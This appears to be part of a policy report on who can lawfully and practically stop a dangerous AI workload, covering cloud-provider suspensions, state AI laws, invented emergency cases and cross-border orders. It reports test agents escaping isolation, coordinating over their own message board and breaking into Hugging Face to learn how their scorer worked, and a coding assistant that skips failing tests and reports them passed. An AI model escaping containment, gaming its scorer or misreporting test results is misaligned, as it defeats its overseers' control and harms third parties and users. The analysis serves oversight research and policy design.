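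The AWS agreement allows AWS to end a contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". An official with no statutory power to stop a workload could therefore ask AWS to stop it, and AWS could agree without breaking its contract. As with OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6, there would be no order for a court to review. This clause is badly suited to an emergency, since it permits AWS to end the contract but doesn't mention a temporary suspension.

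### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, and it ran on AWS. Three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the AWS team that handles abuse told Parler by email that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day. The team's evidence was 98 posts encouraging violence, which it had reported to Parler over several weeks. The team did not believe that Parler's plan to moderate posts with volunteers would work. AWS cut off the service on schedule, after promising to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it elsewhere.

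Parler sued in federal court in Seattle on January 11 and asked Judge Barbara Rothstein to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued. She refused ten days later, after hearing both sides. Parler had argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, but Rothstein found that other clauses let AWS suspend or terminate the account immediately, and that Parler had not denied breaking the rules.

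Parler also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter, a competitor that had recently signed a large contract with AWS. Rothstein called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight". AWS pointed out that it did not host Twitter's main feed, so it had no equivalent service to suspend. Public pressure is a more plausible influence than a conspiracy, since some Amazon employees had called for the company to drop Parler.

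Parler returned on February 15 with a smaller hosting company, after five weeks offline, and in March it dropped its federal lawsuit and sued in state court instead. AWS has since narrowed its right to terminate a contract. It must now show that the problem can't be fixed or that the customer has had 30 days to fix it. AWS can still suspend a customer immediately, which is the power that would matter in an AI emergency.

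A developer that thought its provider had made a mistake would probably do no better in the first weeks than Parler did. Rothstein had to decide whether Parler was likely to win, not whether removing it was wise, and the contract made a win unlikely. A developer would have a stronger case if it could show that the provider had no reasonable basis for its fears. Parler's posts were public, so AWS could quote them to the judge, but a provider accusing a customer's model of hacking might have only a victim's report and a record of network traffic.

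### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli news organisations, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review on August 15 and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to oversee it. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

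Microsoft made this decision without looking at the recordings. Smith said the company's privacy commitments kept it from examining a customer's content, so the review relied on Microsoft's own accounts, contracts, emails and internal messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and the journalists' sources apparently knew more than Microsoft did about what was stored on its machines.

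The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that it moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to AWS. A model able to copy itself could likewise copy itself elsewhere after a warning, and would need much less than 50 days.

Microsoft at least acted narrowly, disabling particular subscriptions and leaving the rest of its work for the Israeli military in place, including cybersecurity services. No court reviewed the decision, and the ministry is not publicly known to have sought a review. Protesting employees and some investors had been pressing Microsoft for months. They may well have been right about the surveillance, but their influence shows that a provider's judgment about a customer can depend on how much trouble the customer is causing it.

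### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stopped the best-known AI attack of 2026 without help from any public authority. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, began communicating through their own message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

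On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. The investigators counted more than 70,000 messages among the agents. They concluded that the agents were trying to learn how their automated scorer worked more than to steal the test answers. If that is right, the attack required no malicious user and no hostility toward the victim.

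The main events, as OpenAI and the investigators have described them, took ten days:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face, whose security team and own AI agents detect and stop the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
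| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face could act quickly because it was defending its own systems, so it didn't need to identify the attacker, prove anything to a third party or ask permission. But shutting the agents out did not suspend the workload they came from. The machines running them stayed under OpenAI's control, and for about a week OpenAI does not seem to have known that it had anything to contain. Nobody else could have told OpenAI, because Hugging Face didn't know either.

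No compute provider is reported to have taken part. Perez attributes the stop to "a private firm's own defenses" and names only Hugging Face and OpenAI. A provider would have had little reason to intervene on its own. OpenAI is a large customer that runs many agents at once, and a provider could not have told an authorised hacking test from an escape using what it can normally see.

A provider could have helped once someone had identified the source. OpenAI's first account described a single system straying from its task, but the August reports instead described hundreds of agents working together. Stopping only the agent in the first account would have left most of the attackers running. Suspending every machine assigned to the test would have stopped them all, provided that none had copied itself elsewhere. In the first hours, when nobody knows how many agents are involved, a broad stop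 by the provider may work better than a precise one by the developer.

### California's cluster duty

California came close to requiring compute providers to prepare for this. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied mainly to developers, but one section covered anyone operating a "computing cluster", defined as a set of linked machines that can be used to train AI and has a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

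An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. The threshold was therefore about 100,000 chips at 16-bit precision and 50,000 at 8-bit. The 60,000-chip cluster in Heim and colleagues' example would have met only the 8-bit threshold. The bill did not specify the precision, but its phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster 8-bit figure, which would have brought that cluster under the law.

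When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to do several things:

- collect the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state Attorney General on request
- be able to promptly shut down all resources that the customer was using to train or run models

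The last duty required the operator to have a capability but did not say when to use it. The bill named no official who could order a shutdown. Developers had to write down the conditions under which they would shut down their own models, but a cluster operator did not have to follow or even see those conditions. The Attorney General could have sued an operator that neglected its duties, seeking an injunction and a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation. A judge might then have ordered the operator to stop a workload, but only in a lawsuit over a violation of the bill. An operator that installed the required controls and chose not to use them would arguably not have violated the bill.

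Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. On September 29, 2025, he signed Senate Bill 53, which left out the shutdown duties for both developers and cluster operators and took effect in January 2026.

The new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority might then call the compute provider, but the law gives it no power to require the provider to do anything. Perez finds the same pattern in American state AI laws generally, which impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to stop a system. Only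 seven of the 40 laws, standards and other instruments he examined in the United States, Europe and Asia contained binding requirements on stopping.

He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI system at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level. SB 1047 would have created that duty in California for large clusters, but not the emergency authority, so the decision to stop a system would have stayed with the provider.

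### Fast machines and slow decisions

A provider's engineers can disable an account in minutes. No public authority can do it faster, because an authority has to reach the provider first. Yet AWS spent weeks reporting posts to Parler before giving it a day's notice of suspension, and Microsoft took 50 days to act against a customer. Both companies used that time to decide whether they were sure enough to act.

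Giving someone the power to stop a machine doesn't ensure that they will use it. Perez describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. People passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, although anyone is allowed to. An engineer at a cloud company has far more reason to hesitate, because the danger is harder to see, the engineer could be wrong, and a mistaken stop might set back a major customer's work by several days.

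The engineer would usually learn of the danger from someone else. Cloud companies have staff who receive complaints about abuse, and the hospital in the earlier example could send them its logs and the addresses the attack came from. These staff also receive many mistaken complaints and some malicious ones. A competitor, or a political campaigner who dislikes the developer, could send convincing fake logs. The sensible first step would be to call the developer, who might honestly reply that nothing was wrong.

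The risk of losing future business makes the provider more cautious about suspending a workload. The developer's next contract could be worth billions of dollars, and a provider known for stopping training runs after unproven complaints would probably lose it to a more patient competitor. The rent at stake in the suspension itself is much smaller. If the 60,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, three days' rent is about $8.6 million, and under the standard AWS terms the customer may still have to pay it.

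The provider's possible losses from doing nothing are less certain. A hospital could sue it for keeping a model running after a clear warning, but no court has settled whether the hospital would win. AWS's standard terms require the customer to cover AWS's losses from such claims, which further reduces its reason to act. This seems to support creating a legal duty more than relying on the provider's goodwill. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud companies already have legal duties over child sexual abuse material on their machines. Lawmakers could similarly require a provider that receives credible evidence of a model attacking others to notify a designated authority within an hour. They could also protect the provider from being sued if it suspends the workload in good faith while it waits for the authority's answer.

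That protection should have conditions, because it would also give the provider less reason to avoid mistaken suspensions. The conditions could require the provider to choose the narrowest stop available, preserve the weights and records, and give the developer its reasons. The provider would then have to restore the service unless the authority confirmed the suspension within the 72 hours suggested for ministers.

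### Investors and competitors

Ramzanali observes that the parent companies of the three largest clouds supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the companies that rent from them. This describes nearly all of the frontier AI market. In October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's restructured business, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Suspending OpenAI's workloads for a week would damage Microsoft's investment, its largest cloud contract and its office software.

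Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it, and sells its own Gemini models in competition with Claude. Its investment gives it a reason to leave a dangerous Claude workload running, while the competition gives it a reason to stop a harmless one. These incentives would affect different people in the company and might be strong at different times, so they don't cancel out, and outsiders couldn't tell which one had decided a particular case.

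A provider seems more likely to be too reluctant to suspend a workload than to abuse its power to do so. A provider caught using a false alarm to hurt a competitor would frighten its other AI customers and invite an antitrust case, but one that fails to act can always say it lacked evidence. Amazon's conduct in June fits this pattern. It was worried about Fable 5 and telephoned officials, but it kept selling the model until Anthropic asked it to stop.

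A provider's fear of losing customers protects developers only if they can leave. Ramzanali argues that moving between clouds is expensive, partly because large data sets take a long time to transfer and providers charge for moving data out. A developer with a half-finished training run on one company's specialised chips may be unable to move for months. That gives the provider more freedom to misuse a suspension, and it means an honest mistake does more harm.

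He recommends separating cloud businesses from their parents' other businesses and requiring clouds to treat customers neutrally. His reasons concern competition and national security, but both measures would also help here. A separate cloud company would have no AI models of its own to favour and presumably no shares in its customers, though it would still want their business. A neutrality rule would have to allow emergency suspensions. Ideally, it would also require the provider to publish how often it suspended each kind of customer, so that a regulator could notice a pattern.

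### When the developer owns the machines

None of this helps if the developer runs its model in its own data centres. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and Meta and xAI have built very large clusters for themselves. If an engineer in Google's cloud division suspended a Gemini workload, the chief executive, who also oversees Gemini's development, could overrule them. SB 1047 would not have changed this, because its duty on cluster operators covered only resources used by a "customer". For its own models, the company would have had only the developer's duty to be able to shut them down.

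The company may still act responsibly, and unlike a cloud company it doesn't have to persuade a customer. It could give a small safety team the authority to halt a workload without asking the people whose product depends on it, and require the board to explain any decision to restart. But management appoints that team and can dissolve it. If management believes the reports of danger are wrong, there is no separate provider with the contractual right and the technical means to suspend the workload anyway.

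Some outsiders could still interrupt the machines. An electricity company could cut the power, a network operator could disconnect the site, and a landlord could intervene if the developer owns its chips but leases the building. These outsiders know even less about the workload than a cloud company does, and they could not interrupt it without affecting everything else on the site. Their contracts were written to deal with unpaid bills and technical faults, so they would probably want an official order before acting.

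Victims can defend themselves, as Hugging Face did. When a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a Google test, those companies could have blocked it from their own networks, but only Google could have ended the test. Australia's law lets officials act directly on the machines, as Britain's new clause 12 would have, but neither could be used on a cluster in the United States.

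## One emergency under each authority

The outcome of the same emergency would depend on which authority handled it. Two invented cases illustrate this: a hospital attack, in which the danger is real and urgent, and a grudge case, in which the danger is a pretext.

### Two invented cases

The hospital attack starts at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, when several hundred AI agents on a rented cluster break into the network of a company that runs nine hospitals and begin deleting patient records. The hospitals' security staff notice at 2:40. By 4:00 they have traced the traffic to a cloud company, whose abuse desk phones the developer. At 5:00 the developer's night engineer replies, honestly but mistakenly, that the agents are in a sealed hacking test and can't reach the internet. The agents use a model that the developer already sells and that earned it more than $500 million last year.

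In the grudge case, a developer's chief executive has gone on television and called the government's AI policy corrupt. Two weeks later, officials learn that the company's coding assistant sometimes skips a failing test and reports that the program passed. The flaw has hurt nobody, and competing assistants have it too. The officials want the model taken offline and call the flaw a danger to national security.

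We assume for now that the developer, the machines and any victims are all in the acting authority's country. We also assume that the AI Kill Switch Act and Britain's new clause 12 are law, with the necessary regulations in place. In the table, we count the estimated hours from 2 a.m. for the hospital attack and from the officials' decision to act for the grudge case. Where a cell has two entries, the first is for the hospital attack.

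| Authority | Who alerts it to the attack | Legal test met? (attack / grudge) | Who receives the order | Time limits in law | Estimated hours to a stop (attack / grudge) | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, export letter | Company executives | Doubtful / doubtful | Developer, perhaps provider | None | 12–36 / 12–24 | Commerce; a court, slowly |
| US Homeland Security, AI Kill Switch Act | Hospitals or provider | Probably / arguably | Developer | Developer reports within 15 days; order has no expiry | 10–24 / 6–24 | The Secretary; D.C. Circuit |
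| UK minister, new clause 12 | Hospitals or data centre | Probably / no | Data-centre operator | Report to Parliament within 7 days; order has no expiry | 6–12 / no lawful stop | The minister; High Court, on lawfulness only |
| Australian Home Affairs Minister | Hospitals | Probably / no | Provider | 24 hours for comment, which the minister can skip; 20 days at most | 8–16 / no lawful stop | The minister; courts, on narrow grounds |
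| European Commission, AI Act | Hospitals, through a national authority | Doubtful / doubtful | Developer | None for a stop | 24–96 / weeks | The Commission; EU General Court |
| National cyber authority, NIS2 | Hospitals or provider | Arguably / no | Provider | The authority sets a deadline | 12–48 / no lawful stop | The authority; national courts |
| AI safety institute | Whoever thinks to call | No power to order | Nobody | None | No stop of its own | Nothing to undo |
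| US federal court, order without notice | Hospitals, as plaintiff | Arguably / probably not | Developer; provider, if the court extends the order | 14 days, extendable once without consent | 24–72 / probably refused | The judge; an appeals court |
| Compute provider, under its contract | Hospitals | Yes / arguably | Nobody; it acts itself | None | 4–12, or never / 24–72, if officials persuade it | The provider; rarely a court |

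The estimates are based on few real timings, and any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In June the Commerce Department took about a day to get from Amazon's first call to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, and it spent much of that time trying to persuade the company. Microsoft, which had prepared its case in advance, got its order against a malware network the day after filing. Nobody has ever used the British clause, and there is no public record of an Australian order to a company, so those estimates mostly reflect how many people would have to be contacted.

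### Who could stop the hospital attack

Whichever authority applies, the hospitals learn of the emergency first and the cloud company second. No official hears about it until a hospital or the cloud company calls. The developer's legal duties to report are little help, because the developer doesn't believe that anything has happened.

The cloud company has the clearest right to suspend the workload and the most direct means of doing so. But the developer, a large customer, is telling the company that the agents are contained. An engineer can stop the workload in minutes, but the estimate is 4 to 12 hours because the abuse desk would probably pass the decision to an executive and a lawyer. If they believe the developer, the company might not act at all.

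The Australian and British powers fit this case best because they don't depend on the developer. Nine hospitals losing their records should satisfy the Australian test, and probably the British requirement of large-scale harm or disruption. Both orders go to a company that can carry them out. The British minister might act a little faster because only one person decides, but could well close the whole data centre.

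Homeland Security would first face a dispute about its power, because the Act excludes tests and the developer says the agents are in one. The department would probably win, but its order would go to the developer, whose engineers still think the agents are contained. The company would probably obey, since it could be fined up to $20 million a day, but its engineers might shut down the agents they can see in the test and miss the ones that got out.

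If neither company acted, cutting the electricity might not end the attack quickly, or at all. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. They think a power cut would be most wanted in a case much like this one, with a moderately dangerous system on identified hardware. The realistic route would go through the courts, so a judge's order might arrive on Sunday or Monday. Even then, the machines might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

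### Who could take down the critic's model

In the grudge case, the American powers are the ones to worry about. The skipped tests arguably fit the draft Kill Switch Act's very broad definition of an incident. The company could argue that a shutdown is far out of proportion to the flaw, and it would probably be right, but its model would be offline while it argued. The Commerce Department's legal case would be weaker still, but the June letter suggests that a weak case can take a model offline for weeks without a court ruling.

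The Australian and British tests rule out this order because they require serious harm or the risk of it. This requirement doesn't delay a response to the hospital attack, because an official who can see that hospitals are losing their records doesn't need extra hours to conclude that the harm is serious. As a safeguard, raising the threshold for an order therefore seems to cause less delay than adding people who must approve it, at least where damage has begun. However, the higher threshold makes officials wait longer when a model has hidden something from its monitors and done no harm yet.

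A threshold still depends on someone applying it honestly. If an Australian minister claimed that a skipped software test threatened the economy, the developer's best protection would probably be a department head who refused to apply for the order.

The provider's contract gives the developer the least protection. Officials could call the provider, mention its government contracts, and ask it to reconsider its relationship with the developer. The developer would then have no official order to challenge.

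### When review is worth the delay

Suppose that an independent reviewer must approve every order before it takes effect, and needs *t* hours to decide. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *h* the damage a real emergency does in an hour, and *W* the cost of one wrongful suspension. Let *d* be the fall in the share of false alarms that lead to an order, so that *d* is 0.25 if the reviewer cuts it from 40% to 15%. The delay costs *p* × *h* × *t* per alarm on average, and the review saves (1 − *p*) × *d* × *W*. Review is worth the delay when:

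(1 − *p*) × *d* × *W* > *p* × *h* × *t*

Suppose one alarm in ten is real, a real emergency costs $50 million an hour, the review takes 12 hours, and *d* is 0.25. The delay then costs an average of 0.1 × $50 million × 12 = $60 million per alarm, and the review saves an average of 0.9 × 0.25 × *W* = 0.225 × *W*. The two are equal when *W*, the cost of a wrongful suspension, is about $267 million.

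A developer that sells $20 billion a year through one model loses about $55 million in sales for each day offline. On the fifth day of a wrongful suspension, the loss would pass $267 million, the level above which the 12-hour review is worth its delay. If the order lapses after three days, the loss is about $164 million and the review isn't worth the delay. If the order can last 20 days, as in Australia, the loss is about $1.1 billion and the review is well worth it. A short expiry can therefore provide much of the protection of a review beforehand.

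The result depends heavily on how long the review takes. A one-hour review with the same accuracy breaks even at $22 million, less than half a day of this developer's sales. An hour leaves little time for checking, but even if *d* fell to 0.05, the review would break even at $111 million, or two days' sales. A phone call to an institute that has already tested the model may therefore be worth more than a careful hearing that takes until Monday.

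The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It treats every hour as equally harmful. If the agents copy themselves to other machines at 5 a.m., an hour's delay before then could cost more than all the hours after it, and no later order can reverse it.
- It assumes that the reviewer never refuses a real emergency. If the reviewer refused 5% of them and each refusal caused another $2 billion of damage, the average cost per alarm would rise by $10 million and the break-even point to $311 million.
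- It treats wrongful orders as mistakes that happen at a fixed rate. Officials with a grudge choose their moment, and some wouldn't try if they expected a review. A reviewer from the same government may catch honest errors and still approve the grudge order.
- It measures *W* by the developer's lost sales. Customers who depend on the model lose money too, and Perez points out that halting some processes, such as a chemical plant, can itself cause the accident everyone fears.

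Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and the break-even cost depends heavily on it. If half of all alarms were real, the break-even cost for the 12-hour review would be $2.4 billion.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The best evidence on how often people stop AI systems is the incident study by Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified the cases separately, and Perez settled their disagreements using written rules and his own judgment. He dropped 187 cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

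In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped in different ways:

| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew it or shut it down | 76 |
| A government agency or the executive ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff worked in real time | 32 |

The 80% figure sounds worse than it is, partly because a product withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In the grudge case there may be no harm to interrupt, and the same is true of many deepfakes once someone has posted them. Because the database collects things that went wrong, it probably also misses many systems that somebody stopped quietly and in time. Cutoffs by platforms and cloud providers account for less than 3% of all cases, which is consistent with their reluctance to act against large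 customers.

Perez also asked why nobody had stopped the 972 systems, all of which could have been stopped in principle. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. In 506 cases he classified the obstacle as legal or institutional, meaning that the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

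The proportions reverse for agents, the systems that act over many steps with little supervision. Perez found 30 technical gaps and only 5 legal ones among them. But 15 of the 30 technical cases involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. Only 6 involved software agents, far too few to say what would be missing in a case like the hospital attack.

The large share of legal gaps is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule classified harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap because victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases. If all of those were technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 28%, though that reading is extreme, since removal is often a legal problem.

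The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. He acknowledges that two models can make the same mistake. Resistance to shutdown appeared only twice in the set, so the record provides very little evidence about systems that try to avoid being stopped.

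### The forty instruments and the missing order

The seven binding instruments in Perez's survey of forty are the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and a Vietnamese law. Of the others, 13 are American state statutes on companion chatbots, and 9 are technical standards or corporate commitments. There is little reason to expect most of these to contain an emergency power, so the figure of seven out of forty somewhat understates what the law provides.

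Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system while it is running, and in the EU AI Act that task falls to private users and overseers. South Korea's law on "intelligent informatization" comes closest to covering the hospital attack. It lets the head of any central government agency require developers, service providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in practice, because the power is spread across the whole government and no particular office is responsible for using it.

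He also concludes that no instrument in force covers the infrastructure AI runs on. This is true of the laws he surveyed, which were written specifically for AI. He did not survey Australia's critical-infrastructure law, which probably lets a minister authorise an order to a compute provider. The NIS2 directive may allow this too. Countries that want this power might therefore get it sooner by amending laws like these than by writing a new AI act.

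Perez's proposed emergency authority would let the agency that oversees a system order compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity. The agency could do this only when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. It would have to give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users, and specify what would allow the system to resume and who could certify it. Each order would expire after a short period unless renewed on fresh evidence, and those affected would get a prompt review.

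This would handle both invented cases well. An official could send the cloud company an order on Saturday morning without waiting for the developer to admit the fault, and the skipped software tests would not qualify as imminent harm. But Perez doesn't set the length of the short period or choose the reviewer, and those details determine how far a dishonest official could abuse the power. The proposal also requires an agency that oversees frontier models, which the United States doesn't have.

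Perez also wants everyone who controls part of a system to agree before deployment on a plan for stopping it together. Colgan and colleagues reach a similar view from their study of electricity. They complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. The hospital attack supports their view, because several authorities could decide by noon but most would struggle to tell an engineer which machines to turn off.

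### Sharing the decision

No authority in the table is both quick in the hospital attack and safe in the grudge case without relying on someone's good character. Dividing the decision can help, but each division adds a new way to fail.

#### A provider's pause, then an official order

The cloud company could suspend the agents on its own for a few hours, so that they don't keep running while it reaches a minister or department and waits for a decision on a longer stop. In the hospital attack, the company might pause the cluster at 5:30 and receive an Australian direction by early afternoon. The official would then take over responsibility for the decision.

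Officials could misuse the pause to get a workload stopped without ordering it. In the grudge case, they could ask the provider for a pause of a few hours, then for a few more. A rule could forbid a second pause on the same evidence and require the provider to record every official who had contacted it. An official's request for a pause should count as an order and go to a court like any other.

Providers also risk acting on faked requests. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A tired engineer could make a similar mistake with a caller who claims to be from the ministry. To verify a request, the provider needs a known number to call back, or the secure channel that new clause 12 would have required.

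California is considering a similar division. Under Governor Gavin Newsom's proposal, as reported in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the developer would be responsible for containing a dangerous system as soon as it discovers the problem. The state could issue a binding order if there was a grave danger and the developer could not or would not act. Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent technical bodies would test these regularly. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

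In the hospital attack, the developer's honest denial would presumably count as failing to act, so the state could step in. The state would first have to establish that failure, which might take an hour or two while records disappear. According to Al Bayan, the order would remain in force during a court challenge. That would stop a developer from using a lawsuit to keep a dangerous system running, but it would also keep the critic's model offline until the lawsuit ended, unless the order had a short expiry date. The proposal's requirement of a catastrophic and imminent threat would protect the critic if officials respected it.

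#### One body certifies, another decides

Requiring an AI safety institute to certify the danger would help most in the grudge case. Its staff could try the coding assistant and its competitors and report that all of these products skip tests. An official who wanted to continue the suspension would then have to explain why it applied only to the critic's product.

The same certificate would do less in the hospital attack, where the dispute is about whether these particular machines are attacking the hospitals, not about what the model can do. The evidence is in network records held by the cloud company and the victims, which a cyber-defence agency is better at reading than an institute that tests models. A law that always required the institute's certificate would send the question to the wrong experts. It would work better to let the agency certify when the alleged danger is an attack in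 progress, and the institute when it is a dangerous ability.

Even if the certificate is due only after the suspension begins, a slow or captured certifier could let the suspension lapse while the danger continues. A second expert body could take over if the first has not answered by a set deadline.

#### A court confirms the order

A judge who must confirm the order within three days provides independence that a certifier inside the government may lack. In the hospital attack, the Saturday order would expire on Tuesday unless the judge confirmed it. By then the developer's engineers should have had time to discover that the agents had escaped, so the hearing might be short. In the grudge case, officials would have to swear that the skipped tests are an emergency, and the developer could question them about the television interview.

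The judge could still end a necessary stop if officials presented the evidence badly. Whatever the ruling, the three-day stop would punish the critic by costing it $55 million a day, and compensation wouldn't bring back customers who had moved to a competitor.

These divisions can be combined. A provider could suspend a workload for up to 12 hours, an official could extend the suspension to three days from its start, and a judge with a certificate could extend it further. Each step should have a stricter test than the last, because the evidence ought to improve with time and a longer suspension does more damage.

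An emergency power must also assign the burden of proof. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it acted on preliminary evidence and set no date for the aircraft's return. According to Perez, the planes could fly again only after specified repairs. An open-ended order like this puts the burden on the company, whereas an order that expires puts it on the government. For an AI model, the government should probably carry the burden for the first three days. Once a court has accepted that the model attacked a hospital, it makes sense for the developer to show that it has fixed the problem.

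### When the developer, machines and victims are in different countries

Now suppose the developer is in California, the rented cluster is in Ireland and the hospitals are in Australia. The Australian minister can still tell the hospitals to disconnect, but has no practical power over the Irish machines. An Irish authority that supervises the cloud company under NIS2 could instruct it, but the authority's lawyers would have to accept that harm to Australian hospitals counts as an incident it can remedy under the directive. The Irish government would have to issue any British-style order to close the building, even though nobody has yet seen any damage in Ireland.

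An order to a company would reach further than an order covering one building. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could give the Californian developer an order wherever its machines were, and a Californian court could order a company within its jurisdiction to stop an activity abroad. The cloud company could suspend the customer's account in every region under the same contract. In June, Amazon cut off Anthropic's two models everywhere after a request from one customer.

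A government can use that reach just as easily to act on a grudge. If it has power over a developer or a large cloud company, it can take a critic's model away from customers around the world who can't vote that government out. Britain faced this in June, when it asked Washington for an exemption and did not get one.

Courts disagree about how far abroad their orders should apply. Perez cites a 2017 decision in which Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide. Two years later, the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal under European privacy law. Perez leaves open the question of cross-border AI orders. Neither decision concerned an emergency, so a judge asked to stop the Irish cluster would have little precedent to follow.

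A single deployment can also be spread over several countries. Perez distinguishes the model from the program that sends it instructions and carries out its answers, and the two often run on different companies' servers. If the Irish cloud company shuts down the program, the developer may start it again in Singapore. If an American company stops the model from answering, the program can still carry out answers it has already received. Someone would have to coordinate the stops, but nobody has the authority to do that across borders.

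The response to the Conficker computer worm shows what happens without that authority. After the worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation suits a slow-moving threat whose opponents all want the same thing. It looks much less reliable when a company would lose its largest customer by cooperating, or when two of the governments involved don't trust each other.

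Officials would also need to know where the machines are. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments could track chips through manufacturers and distributors with existing technology. They judge that chips that securely report their own location are not ready, and that no working prototypes exist. They want international tracking to start soon because it will become harder as chips spread. A register of large clusters, with an emergency contact for each, would be a modest first step and would have saved the Australian hospitals some time.

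Aviation gives the victims' countries more control. China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, Europe on March 12, and the United States on March 13. Other countries did not have to wait for the United States, where Boeing is based, because each country controls its own airspace. A country under attack over the internet can block known addresses, but the agents can switch to others while the machines keep running abroad.

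Countries could agree to honour one another's suspension orders automatically. That would stop the hospital attack quickly, but it would also let a government with a grudge suspend workloads in every participating country. A safer agreement would require the country hosting the machines to arrange a pause of perhaps 24 hours when another government sends network records of an attack in progress. An unproven claim about what a model might do would not be enough. The host country would decide on any longer suspension under its own law, with its own experts.

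The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime already requires each member country to have an office that answers requests at any hour, mainly to preserve evidence and help investigators. Members could agree to use the same offices for emergency pauses, though each country would still need a domestic law authorizing someone to order one. If the host government had no such law, or refused to help, the Australian hospitals would have to rely on the cloud company. If the developer owned the Irish cluster, the hospitals would have to persuade the same night engineer who thinks the agents are sealed in.
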